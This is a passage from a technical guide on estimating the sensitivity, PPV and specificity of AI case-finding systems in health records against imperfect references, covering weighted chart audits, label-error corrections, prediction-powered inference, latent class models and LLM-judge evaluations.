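If reviewers find no errors in a group, software that uses a standard weighted calculation may treat the group's error rate as exactly zero, with no uncertainty, however few charts they read. The resulting intervals can be very narrow. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looks for pregnant people in police reports of car crashes. The researchers sampled heavily where their model was unsure, weighted the results, and reported a specificity of 1.000 with an interval of 1.000 to 1.000 from 174 reviewed reports. Even if all 174 had been non-cases with equal weights, finding no errors would have been compatible with an error rate of up to 1.7%. The researchers do state clearly that their sensitivity applies only within the group they sampled, which a keyword filter had already selected.

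Large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. In the table above, wrongly accepting one patient in the last group as a case would add 289 nonexistent missed cases to the estimate. A second reviewer should check every apparent case in a heavily weighted group, mixed with some apparent non-cases so that the selection doesn't reveal the first reviewer's answer.

### Heart device infections at Veterans Affairs

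The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for military veterans, uses software to look for infections after operations to implant pacemakers and other heart devices. The software estimates each patient's probability of infection from codes, prescriptions, laboratory orders and keywords in the notes. Staff then read the charts of patients with a probability of at least 10%.

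Basnet, Mull and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging a large language model to support expansion of surveillance activities*, tested whether GPT-4o could help with the second step. Of 12,927 procedures, 334 (2.58%) reached the threshold for manual review. From the reviewed procedures, the researchers chose 50 with an infection and 50 without. GPT-4o detected an infection in all 50 infected cases and in none of the others, but errors about the timing and type of infection lowered its sensitivity to 82% (95% interval 69% to 91%).

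The sample included none of the 12,593 procedures below the threshold, so this design can measure how well the model reads charts that the first tool has selected, but not what share of all device infections the two steps would find together. If the first tool found half of all infections and the second step had a sensitivity of 82% for those, the two steps together would find 41% of all infections.

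An earlier paper on the same procedures suggests that the first tool missed more than half of the infections. In *Cardiac Implantable Device Infection Surveillance Algorithm*, Mull, Golenbock and colleagues (2025) report that reviewers found infections in 98 of the 334 patients, a PPV of 29.3%. The researchers then refined the tool, partly by adding records of care that VA had paid for elsewhere. The new version flagged 205 procedures that the old one had not. Reviewers read a random 50 of these and found 37 infections (74%). This implies that the original tool missed about 150 infections, so its sensitivity was at most about 40%. The researchers do not report reviewing the procedures that neither version flagged, which could include more infections.

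Basnet and colleagues describe the first tool as highly effective at ruling out infection, which is hard to reconcile with these results. They also give its PPV as 74%, but that figure comes from the 50 newly flagged procedures, not the 334.

The original validation of the tool did include patients below the threshold. Mull, Stolzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Method to Flag Cardiac Implantable Device Infections by Integrating Text Mining*, reviewed 232 of the 299 procedures above it and 131 of the 9,307 below it. They found 101 infections in the first group and 6 in the second, and reported a sensitivity of 94.4%, which is simply 101 / 107. The paper's counts for each range of probability make it possible to apply the missing weights:

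| Predicted probability of infection | Procedures | Charts read | Infections found | Estimated infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 8,883 | 68 | 2 | 261 |
| 1% to 3% | 224 | 11 | 1 | 20 |
| 3% to 10% | 200 | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| 10% to 50% | 193 | 126 | 36 | 55 |
| 50% or more | 106 | 106 | 65 | 65 |

About 120 of the estimated 413 infections were above the threshold, so the weighted sensitivity is 29%, not 94%. Specificity rises from the reported 48.8% to about 98%.

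The 29% is very uncertain because most of the estimated missed infections come from two patients in a group of 68. Allowing for chance in that group gives a range of about 11% to 65%, which is still far below 94%. The weighted figures imply that 4.3% of procedures led to an infection. This is plausible because reviewers in an earlier VA project, *Development and Validation of a Semi-Automated Surveillance Algorithm for Cardiac Device Infections*, read the charts for 2,107 procedures and found infections in 4.6%.

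Label errors can't explain the difference between 94% and 29%, since both figures use the same reviewers' decisions. Reviewing a few hundred more charts from the lowest group would have narrowed the range considerably. Evaluators can often find this kind of mistake by checking whether a published paper gives the number of patients in each group as well as the number reviewed.

### Getting more from the records nobody reviewed

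The Begg–Greenes correction uses unreviewed records only to count how many patients the system flagged. Most systems also give each patient a score, and newer methods use the whole population's scores to make estimates more precise.

Gao, Bonzel and colleagues (2023), in *ssROC*, developed one such method for health records, building on earlier work by Gronsbell and Cai. It has two steps:

1. Use the reviewed charts to estimate how the probability of disease depends on the score. The result is a smooth curve, m(S), where S is the score.
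2. Use the curve to give every unreviewed patient a probability of disease, and calculate sensitivity from those probabilities:

Se = sum of m(S) over flagged patients / sum of m(S) over all patients.

If the score had only two values, flagged and unflagged, m(S) would be the PPV for flagged patients and 1 − NPV for unflagged patients, and this formula would be the Begg–Greenes correction. The first step matters because a system's own scores may be too high or too low, so a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of patients with that score have the disease.

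Gao and colleagues tested the method on five diseases at Mass General Brigham, with 97 to 189 reviewed charts for each. On average, its estimates were 30% to 60% less variable than estimates from the reviewed charts alone.

Those conditions were easier than those in a search of a whole population. Each dataset contained only patients with at least one related diagnosis code, and between 17% and 68% of the reviewed patients had the disease. The estimates therefore don't cover patients without a code. The method also assumes that evaluators chose the charts completely at random, so it doesn't directly apply to an audit that samples some groups more heavily.

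Prediction-powered inference, a more general approach, can handle unequal sampling. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, apply it to the true positive rate, which is sensitivity, and the false positive rate, which is 1 − specificity. It begins with the ordinary estimate from the reviewed charts and adds a correction:

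Se(corrected) = Se(reviewed) + ω × [Se*(all) − Se*(reviewed)].

Se* is what sensitivity would be if a model's predicted probabilities of disease were correct. An evaluator calculates it by dividing the sum of the probabilities for flagged patients by the sum for all patients, once across every record and once across only the reviewed charts. The false positive rate uses the same formula, but with each patient's predicted probability of *not* having the disease.

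Suppose the reviewed charts give a sensitivity of 84%. The predicted sensitivity is 86% in those charts but 90% across the whole population, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many hard cases. If ω is 0.8, the corrected estimate is 84% + 0.8 × (90% − 86%) = 87.2%.

The predictions don't have to be accurate. If they are too high or too low everywhere, much the same error appears in both Se* values and mostly cancels. The multiplier ω depends on how closely the predictions match the reviewers' decisions, and is near zero when the predictions are useless. If evaluators sampled some groups more heavily, they weight the reviewed charts in both terms, as in an ordinary audit.

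Zou and colleagues show that the predictions can even come from the system under evaluation. They must be probabilities, because with yes-or-no predictions every patient predicted to be a case is also flagged, so both Se* values are 100% and the correction is zero.

In their real-data example, they estimated how well a wine's density identifies it as red, using labels for roughly a fifth of the wines and a very accurate model's predictions for all of them. Adding the predictions reduced the standard error of the true positive rate from 0.026 to 0.012, about as much as quadrupling the number of labels would. A hospital shouldn't expect as large a reduction, because the model separated red from white almost perfectly and about a quarter of the wines were red.

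### When the predictions don't help

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning how many records to review. When unreviewed records far outnumber reviewed ones, using the predictions reduces the number of labels needed to estimate an average by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the predictions and the true answers. For a yes-or-no prediction, evaluators can calculate R² from prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. The system in the running example has an R² of about 0.58, so an evaluator estimating the disease's prevalence would need to review about 58% fewer charts.

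That saving doesn't apply to sensitivity, because most of the correlation comes from the 900 cases the system flagged, while the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from the 100 it missed. The predictions would reduce that uncertainty only if they identified which unflagged patients are likely to be cases. A second model that uses different evidence, such as laboratory results, might do this better than the system's own score.

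Small samples can also make the correction harmful. Evaluators have to estimate ω from the reviewed charts, and with few charts they may get it badly wrong. In *No Free Lunch* (2026), Mani, Xu and colleagues analyse this problem for averages. When the data follow a normal distribution, predictions improve the estimate of the average only if their correlation with the truth is above 1 / √(n − 2), where *n* is the number of labels, and below that threshold they make it worse. The threshold is about 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 102.

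The confidence intervals can also be too narrow. If evaluators use the same charts to choose ω and to estimate the result, the usual calculation always gives a narrower interval than the reviewed charts alone would, even when the estimate is less precise. In an experiment on protein data with 20 labels, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, although the predictions were good (a correlation of 0.81). It is safer to choose ω on one half of the charts, make the estimate on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results.

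These thresholds are for averages rather than sensitivity, but a case-finding audit can easily have too little information. Only true cases contribute to sensitivity, so a random audit of 1,000 charts at 1% prevalence provides about 10 useful labels. If reviewers find no cases among the low-scoring patients, no method can estimate from the unreviewed records how many cases are there. With ssROC, the answer would depend largely on how the software extends the curve into the range of scores where reviewers saw no cases. Across nearly 100,000 patients, an error of 0.1 percentage points in that part of the curve changes the estimated number of missed cases by about 100.

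## Correcting results with known label error rates

Evaluators can't always get charts reviewed, and someone rereading a published study may have only its two-by-two table. If an earlier audit measured the reference's sensitivity (*a*) and specificity (*b*), an evaluator can still solve the distortion formulas for the true accuracy. The calculation takes only a few minutes, but the result depends heavily on *a* and *b*, so a developer who assumes convenient values can make almost any system look good.

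### Solving for the true values

Solving the earlier formula for measured PPV gives

PPV = (measured PPV − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1).

The same formula gives prevalence if the evaluator applies it to the whole population instead of the flagged patients:

π = (share of patients with a positive label − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1).

This second version is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. For the registry with 898 entries per 100,000 people, where *a* is 70% and *b* is 99.8%, the estimator gives (0.898% − 0.2%) / 0.698 = 1%, the true prevalence.

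The corrections for sensitivity and specificity are easiest to write with counts:

Se = (flagged patients with a positive label − (1 − b) × all flagged patients) / (all positive labels − (1 − b) × all patients)

Sp = (unflagged patients with a negative label − (1 − a) × all unflagged patients) / (all negative labels − (1 − a) × all patients).

In the formula for sensitivity, the subtraction leaves the number of flagged cases in the numerator and the number of all cases in the denominator, each multiplied by *a* + *b* − 1. This factor cancels, so the evaluator needs only *b* to correct sensitivity and only *a* to correct specificity.

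Gart and Buck published an equivalent correction in 1966, and Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) gave the version in counts. Sherwin derived the correction again to adjust the results of a brain scan for dementia. The reference for the scan was clinical criteria with 83% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

Some evaluators may be using the wrong formula. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared the Staquet method with one they attributed to a 1996 paper by Brenner. In one of their examples, a cell test for precancerous changes had a measured sensitivity of 65% against biopsy. The Staquet method raised this to 89%, while the "Brenner" method lowered it to 50%. Sherwin suspects that they misread Brenner, whose equations calculate measured accuracy from true accuracy. He appears to be right, because the equations they used work in that direction and so distort the measured values a second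 time. If errors are independent and the test is better than chance, a correction should never lower sensitivity.

### PPV depends mainly on the cases the registry misses

In the running example, the system had a measured PPV of 45.2% against a registry with no false entries (*b* = 100%). The corrected PPV depends on the share of cases the registry lists:

| Assumed *a* | Corrected PPV |
|---|---|
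| 80% | 56% |
| 70% (the true value) | 65% |
| 60% | 75% |

All three values of *a* could look reasonable to someone who had not audited the registry. If a hospital requires a PPV of 60%, whether it adopts the system depends on which value is used. A developer could also assume that the registry lists only half of all cases and announce a PPV of 90%.

### Sensitivity depends on rare false entries

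When the registry also listed 0.2% of non-cases, the system's measured sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%. The correction works only if the evaluator knows *b* very precisely:

| Assumed *b* | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 79% |
| 99.8% (the true value) | 90% |
| 99.7% | 105% |

Assuming that the registry has no false entries leaves the whole error uncorrected, while overestimating the rate of false entries by a tenth of a percentage point produces an impossible result.

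Few studies measure specificity this well. According to *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), researchers typically estimate a test's error rates from tens or hundreds of samples. Suppose an audit checked 1,000 people without the disease and found two in the registry. The 95% interval for the false-entry rate would run from about 0.02% to 0.7%, so the corrected sensitivity could be from 72% to 100%. To measure that rate to within 0.05 percentage points, the auditors would need to check about 31,000 people without the disease.

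Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a real example of the problem. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. The test's specificity came from a study that included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, but it would have been 5.7% if that person had tested negative.

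Looking for false entries among the positive labels takes much less work. If auditors read 200 of the registry's 898 entries, they should find about 44 false ones. They can then estimate the number of false entries in the whole registry and divide it by the number of non-cases to get 1 − *b*. This would narrow the range for sensitivity to roughly 84% to 97%.

### Impossible answers

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) lists the conditions for a corrected value between 0% and 100%. The labels must be better than chance, and the share of positive labels must be between 1 − *b* and *a*. If errors are independent, a measured PPV of 45.2% therefore contradicts a claim that the registry lists only 40% of cases, because the corrected PPV would be 113%.

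Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that correction gave impossible values for data on tooth decay, where the labels came from dentists' visual inspections. The inspections marked 21 of 407 teeth as decayed. With a *b* of 99.5%, about two of those labels should have been wrong, leaving 19 decayed teeth. But a laser device had flagged 20 of the 21, so its corrected sensitivity was 104%.

Corrected estimates above 100% are easy to hide by rounding them or cutting them off at 100%. In one of Sherwin's invented examples, the published specificity is 100%, but his formula gives 101.5%. An evaluator should report such a result because it shows a problem with the assumed error rates, the assumption of independence, or a small sample, although it can't show which.

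It can, however, rule out some values of *a* and *b*, and Edwards and colleagues recommend leaving those out of any range. In the running example, 267 of the 98,605 unflagged patients (0.27%) had a positive label. A false-entry rate above 0.27% would put sensitivity above 100%, which is impossible.

The correction also becomes unstable as *a* + *b* approaches 100%, where the labels are no better than chance, because dividing by *a* + *b* − 1 magnifies every error in the measured value. With *b* = 100%, an error of 2 points becomes about 3 points when *a* = 70% and 10 points when *a* = 20%.

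### Carrying the uncertainty through

A corrected score needs an interval that reflects uncertainty about *a* and *b* as well as about the measured score. Simulation is the simplest way to get one:

1. Draw a value of *a* from a Beta distribution, a curve of possible values between 0 and 1. If the registry listed *x* of *n* known cases, Ausvet, which provides an online calculator for this purpose, sets the two parameters to x + 1 and n − x + 1.
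2. Draw *b* and the measured PPV in the same way from their own data.
3. Calculate the corrected PPV.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose auditors found 70 of 100 known cases in the registry, and false entries are negligible. The simulation gives a PPV between about 57% and 76%. Treating the 70% as exact would give an interval of only 61% to 68%. Reading 200 flagged charts would give 58% to 71% without any assumption about how the registry's errors relate to the system's, so it is usually a better use of available reviewers.

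Simulation works badly for sensitivity when *b* is uncertain. With two false entries among 1,000 non-cases, nearly half of the draws would give an impossible sensitivity. A Bayesian model avoids this by using the Beta distributions as priors, or starting beliefs, and considering only possible combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Flor and colleagues compared traditional and Bayesian intervals for prevalence on almost a million simulated datasets. The traditional intervals contained the true value too rarely, partly because most treat *a* and *b* as known. The Bayesian intervals did well, as did a newer formula by Lang and Reiczigel.

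A Bayesian estimate of prevalence can have more than one peak. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) analyzes a COVID-19 survey in California in which 1.5% of people tested positive and the test's false positive rate was about 0.5%. The posterior distribution for prevalence had a second peak at zero, because false positives could account for all the positive results. An interval calculated as an estimate plus or minus a margin would not show this second peak.

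Complicated models can also fail in ways that are hard to see. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *When Bayes goes bad*, estimated how many people in Melbourne had COVID-19 antibodies from 4,799 blood samples, 77 of them positive. Their estimate fell towards zero as they added variables such as postcode and age. They traced much of this to weak priors on those variables, which changed the model's estimate of the test's specificity and so lowered the estimated prevalence. Evaluators who adjust for age or hospital could have the same problem. They can check for it by comparing the share of positive labels the model predicts with the share in the data.

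### What studies of language-model judges found

AI developers often use one language model to mark another's answers as right or wrong. This judge is an imperfect reference that accepts a share *a* of right answers and rejects a share *b* of wrong ones. The share of answers that are actually right corresponds to PPV, so the same correction applies.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with an *a* of 90% and a *b* of 70%. When they used 200 human labels to measure these rates, their corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals for the uncorrected score almost never did.

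They suggest that about 200 labels can also be enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, but their example is unusually easy. The judge accepts 30% of answers, the same share it would accept if every answer were wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval cannot extend below it. Their variance formula implies that if a third of the answers were right, an interval of that width would require nearly 900 labels split equally between right and wrong answers, or about 700 with the best split.

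The best split puts more labels where errors matter most. For the PPV of a case-finding system scored against a registry with very few false entries, this means using nearly all the labels on known cases to measure *a*.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether human labels are better used to measure the judge or to score the answers directly. For a judge with equal *a* and *b*, measuring the judge is better only if both are above about 85%, even when half of the answers are right, which is the most favorable case for the judge. None of seven judges was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

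Prediction-powered inference, which audits can also use, generally makes better use of human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this method has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on real votes comparing pairs of chatbots, with 40 to 50 human labels for each pair. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to be of practical use. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, with coverage close to the intended level.

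But prediction-powered inference needs labels from the population under study. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the share of right answers differs between the labeled and unlabeled data, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimator stays accurate as long as *a* and *b* are the same in both. Researchers may therefore be tempted to measure the error rates once and reuse them elsewhere.

### Error rates from another hospital

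Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make a comparison less accurate, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. It compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers, with an a + b − 1 of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

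The same thing can happen with registries. Suppose an audit at one hospital finds that the registry lists 80% of cases, but it lists only 60% at another. If a system has a measured PPV of 45.2% at the second hospital, correcting it with the first hospital's figure gives 56%, when the true PPV is 75%. The mistake can just as easily overstate the PPV. Error rates can also differ between hospitals with the same reporting practices. Sweden's cancer register misses more cases in older patients, so *a* will be lower at a hospital that treats more of them.

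An evaluator who borrows error rates should look for an audit with similar patients, record-keeping and case definition, and preferably check some local charts. If a small local check finds no difference from the borrowed rates, that is only weak evidence that they apply. In Fiedler's comparison of two models on mathematics questions, the judge's quality did not differ clearly between the models, yet using the same correction for both still produced a significant difference where there was almost none.

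### When the errors may be related

All these corrections assume that the system's errors are unrelated to the registry's. Obradović shows how to calculate the possible range of true accuracy without that assumption. In the running example with no false entries, the registry lists 700 of 1,000 cases, and the system flags 630 of them. It could have flagged anywhere from none to all of the other 300:

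| Assumption about the 300 unlisted cases | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 63% to 93% | 45% to 67% |
| The system misses at least half | 63% to 78% | 45% to 56% |
| The system finds the same share as among listed cases (independence) | 90% | 65% |

The middle row assumes what Obradović calls the "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference makes an error, the system is more likely than not to make the same one. This assumption is plausible if both rely on the same clinical notes. But it would be wrong for the system in this example, which really finds 270 of the 300, so evaluators need a reason for choosing it.

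Obradović's method also allows for uncertainty about the reference. If *a* could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, the PPV could be between 45% and 79%. This range reflects the evaluator's uncertainty better than a single corrected PPV of 65%.

### Reporting a range

The safest way to report a correction is to give the measured score first, then the corrected scores for all plausible values of *a* and *b*, with the evidence for those values. Evaluators should choose the values before they see how the system performed, and use the same ones for every system they compare.

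A hospital can also calculate how incomplete the labels would have to be to change its decision. Suppose it requires a PPV of 50% and measures 45.2% against a registry with no false entries. The true PPV reaches 50% only if the registry lists no more than about 90% of cases. The Swedish register lists about 78% of known pancreatic cancers, which would give a corrected PPV of 58%. It lists more than 98% of breast cancers, so the corrected PPV would be at most 46% and the hospital should turn the system down.

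## Estimating accuracy without a trusted reference

All the corrections so far need something the evaluator trusts, either reviewed charts or measured error rates. Without these, an evaluator can combine several flawed sources, such as a registry, diagnosis codes and drug records, or have a model produce the labels. But these methods replace outside knowledge with assumptions, some of which are easy to overlook and hard to check.

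### Joining several sources into one label

A composite reference applies a fixed rule to two or more sources. A common rule counts a patient as a case if any source is positive. Suppose a registry lists 70% of cases and no non-cases, while diagnosis codes flag 80% of cases and 0.5% of non-cases. If the two sources miss cases independently, together they miss 6% of cases (30% × 20%), so the composite has a reference sensitivity of 94%.

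That looks like a clear improvement. But at 1% prevalence, a system that made no errors would get these scores:

| Reference | *a* | *b* | Measured sensitivity | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry alone | 70% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Codes alone | 80% | 99.5% | 61.8% | 80% |
| Either source | 94% | 99.5% | 65.5% | 94% |
| Both sources | 56% | 100% | 100% | 56% |

In 100,000 patients, the "either" rule labels 940 real cases and 495 non-cases as positive, so the perfect system appears to miss a third of all cases. Adding another source that is as accurate as the codes and has independent errors would raise *a* to 98.8% but lower the perfect system's measured sensitivity to 50%.

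*Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* warns that adding tests to a composite can make it less accurate, and that the results depend on prevalence. At 10% prevalence, the "either" rule would give the perfect system a measured sensitivity of 95%. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) concludes that such a composite is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect reference only if every source has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are unrelated to those of the test under evaluation. Tests for chlamydia do not meet these conditions.

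The 94% is also uncertain. If every patient the codes miss is also missing from the registry, such as frail people who never had a biopsy, the composite finds no more cases than the codes alone, and *a* is 80%.

Evaluators can use different references for different measures. In this example, the "either" rule is the best reference for PPV, and the registry alone is better for sensitivity. The "both" rule also keeps out false entries, but patients who appear in two sources tend to have well-documented disease, which a system can find more easily. Whatever the rule, the system's own flags must not be one of the sources. If they were part of an "either" rule, every flag would count as correct and measured PPV would be 100%.

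### Treating the true status as unknown

A latent class model doesn't treat any source as the truth. Each patient's true status is an unobserved, or latent, variable, and the evaluator estimates prevalence and the accuracy of every source together. The system under evaluation can be one of the sources. There are three steps:

1. Count the patients with each combination of results.
2. Write a formula for the expected share of patients with each combination. For two sources with independent errors, the share positive on both is π × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂).
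3. Find the values of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity that best reproduce the counts.

Estimating accuracy without a trusted reference can give a single answer only if there are at least as many independent equations as unknowns. Two sources produce four combinations of positive and negative results, but the shares of patients in each must add up to 100%, so only three of the equations are independent. The five unknowns are prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of each source.

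| Data | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two sources, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three sources, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Three sources, one population, with shared errors possible between any two | 7 | 13 |

The second row is the Hui–Walter method. *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* extends this method and applies it to Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. The method assumes that the two populations differ in prevalence and that each source has the same accuracy in both populations. The second assumption would probably fail for the Swedish cancer register if one population were much older than the other, because the register misses more cases in older patients.

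*Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* used 93 wound specimens. Two tests, a DNA test and a culture, gave too few equations, so the estimates changed with the software's starting values. The researchers had to add a third test, the Gram stain, to get estimates they could interpret.

Another solution is to supply the missing information as priors. Homco, Carabin and colleagues (2020), in *Validity of Medical Record Abstraction and Electronic Health Record–Generated Reports*, did this with data from 21 primary care practices in Oklahoma. They wanted to know whether patients had received recommended care, such as help to stop smoking. They had two sources, abstractors who read the records and automatic reports from the record software. For the smoking measure, they estimated the abstractors' specificity with two sets of priors:

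| Range allowed by the prior | Estimated specificity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 100% | 70.7% | 51.0% to 98.2% |
| 80% to 100% | 86.0% | 80.2% to 98.7% |

Both intervals cover nearly the whole range the researchers had allowed, so the data added very little information. The estimated share of patients who received the recommended care was more stable, at 82.3% and 83.0%. Homco and colleagues also report that allowing for shared errors made little difference, but data from two sources in one population can't show whether the sources share errors.

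### When the sources share errors

Having enough equations doesn't protect against shared errors. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and that the clinical notes describe it clearly in 600 cases and barely mention it in the other 400. A case-finding system and the hospital's coders both read the notes, and each finds 95% of the clear cases and 10% of the others. A registry that relies on laboratory reports lists 70% of each group. None of the three produces false positives.

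A latent class model that assumes independent errors would give these estimates:

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1,000 | 682 |
| System's sensitivity | 61% | 89% |
| Codes' sensitivity | 61% | 89% |
| Registry's sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| False entries in the registry | 0 | 222 |

These estimates reproduce the observed counts exactly, so no test of fit would reveal a problem. Because the system and the codes agree so often, the calculation equates their agreement with disease and classifies nearly all the cases found only in the registry as false entries. A developer could use this result to argue that almost a third of the registry is wrong, when in fact every entry is correct and the system misses 39% of cases.

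An evaluator can model shared errors, but doing so adds two unknowns for each pair of sources. More sources help only if some of them use different evidence. A second program that reads the same notes would make the problem in this example worse.

*Simplifying the estimation of diagnostic testing accuracy over time* reports that simple rules for assigning disease status can perform as well as a latent class model if every source has a very high specificity.

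### Using probabilities as labels

Some records leave doubt about whether the patient has the disease. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) argue in *Dichotomization of the reference standard* that forcing an expert panel to answer yes or no in such cases can bias estimates of accuracy. The panel can instead give each patient a probability of disease.

Swerdel, Hripcsak and Ryan, in *PheValuator* (2019), describe a way to do this without reading any charts. They used it to evaluate rules based on diagnosis codes, but an evaluator could score an AI system in the same way. For heart attacks, the method works as follows:

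1. Find people who almost certainly had one. They must have at least five heart attack codes, including two from hospital stays.
2. Choose random people with none of these codes as likely non-cases, in a ratio that matches the estimated prevalence.
3. Train a model to distinguish the two groups using their other diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests. The model can't use the codes that defined the groups, because it would simply repeat them.
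4. Apply the model to about two million random people to get a probability for each.
5. Add up the probabilities. A flagged patient with a probability of 72% adds 0.72 to the true positives and 0.28 to the false positives.

In the paper's illustration of PheValuator, five flagged patients have a 99%, 72%, 22%, 15% and 0% chance of having the condition. These probabilities add up to 2.08 expected true positives, and dividing by five gives a PPV of 42%. The ssROC method uses a similar sum but first checks the scores against reviewed charts. PheValuator does not, so its results depend on whether the probabilities are right.

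Swerdel and colleagues compared their estimates of PPV with published chart reviews of similar rules:

| Rule | PPV from chart review | Average PPV from PheValuator |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, by length of hospital stay | 88% | 63% |
| Heart attack, as main reason for admission | 86% | 70% |
| Stroke | 87% | 60% |
| Chronic kidney disease, codes and kidney tests | 96% | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease, codes only | 63% | 72% |

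They describe PheValuator as conservative, but the last row shows that its estimates aren't always lower. Some of the differences may be real, because the chart reviews used other databases and earlier years. But gaps of 15 to 27 points are large enough to change a hospital's decision. Nobody checked PheValuator's probabilities against the patients' charts.

The estimates also depend on how a near-certain case is defined. As the researchers raised the requirement for atrial fibrillation from two codes to ten, the estimated sensitivity of ordinary rules generally rose and their estimated PPV fell. The data can't show which requirement gives the correct estimates.

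PheValuator's model is trained on people with many recorded diagnoses, so it can't reliably recognize undiagnosed disease, which is a particular weakness when evaluating AI case-finding. Among people with three low kidney function results in a year, PheValuator counted about 37% as false positives. Swerdel and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have had undiagnosed kidney disease. Finding those people would lower an AI system's measured accuracy, as it would if clinicians' diagnoses were the reference.

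### Probabilities from proxy labels

Other methods start from proxy labels, rough indicators of disease such as the number of diagnosis codes or mentions of the disease in the notes. Hong, Nelson and Williamson (2026), in *Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings*, tested three such methods on simulated records, whose true labels they knew. They varied the prevalence, the complexity of the records and the quality of the proxies, and generated 2,500 datasets for each combination.

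One measure was the AUC, the chance that a method gives a random case a higher score than a random non-case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the most realistic simulation of a rare condition (5% prevalence) with good proxies, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 94%, but a PPV of only 53%. In the simplest simulation, where the poor proxies had no relation to the disease, all three methods had AUCs of only about 0.52 to 0.56.

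Although the classifier ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.95, its estimated probabilities were far from the true ones, with a mean squared difference of 0.25. At 5% prevalence, giving every patient a probability of zero would produce an error of at most 0.05. For the error to reach 0.25, the estimated probabilities must have averaged at least 20%, so adding them up to count cases would give at least four times the true number.

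The ranking can still help evaluators choose charts for an audit. Hong and colleagues tried this on 1,028 encounters at Kaiser Permanente Washington in which patients might have had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. They selected 80 encounters with high probabilities, 80 with low ones and 40 from the middle. Notes in these samples mentioned anaphylaxis 4.8 to 6.6 times on average, compared with 3.1 times in a random sample, which suggests the method selected more informative charts. But the researchers had no chart-review results for these encounters, so they couldn't tell whether the samples included more real cases.

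### Known cases but no known non-cases

If a registry misses patients but contains hardly any false entries, the people on it are known cases and everyone else is of unknown status. Statisticians call such data positive-unlabeled.

The standard correction assumes that no non-case gets a positive label and that every case has the same chance, *a*, of getting one. A model can learn to predict which patients have a positive label. Under these assumptions,

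probability of disease = probability of a positive label / *a*.

An evaluator can sum these probabilities, as in PheValuator. To estimate PPV alone, the evaluator only needs to divide the measured value by *a*. This is the earlier correction for known error rates with *b* = 100%.

The labels alone can't determine *a*, the share of true cases they capture. A registry with 700 entries could list 70% of 1,000 cases or 35% of 2,000. Some evaluators find patients whose records leave no doubt about the disease, and use the share of them with a positive label as *a*. Others use an outside estimate. *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness* (Ford, Rooney and colleagues, 2020) describes a Bayesian method in which researchers supply the likely rate of missing diagnoses as a prior. The method was meant to correct estimated associations between diseases and other variables,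 not to measure a system's accuracy.

Cases often differ in their chance of a positive label. In the earlier cancer example, the registry listed 95% of advanced cancers but only 20% of early ones, and the system's true PPV was 62% but its measured PPV was 50.5%. An evaluator who estimated *a* from the obvious, advanced cases would use 95% and get a corrected PPV of 53%. Using the registry's true overall rate, 72.5%, would give 70%, which is too high because the system and the registry miss many of the same patients.

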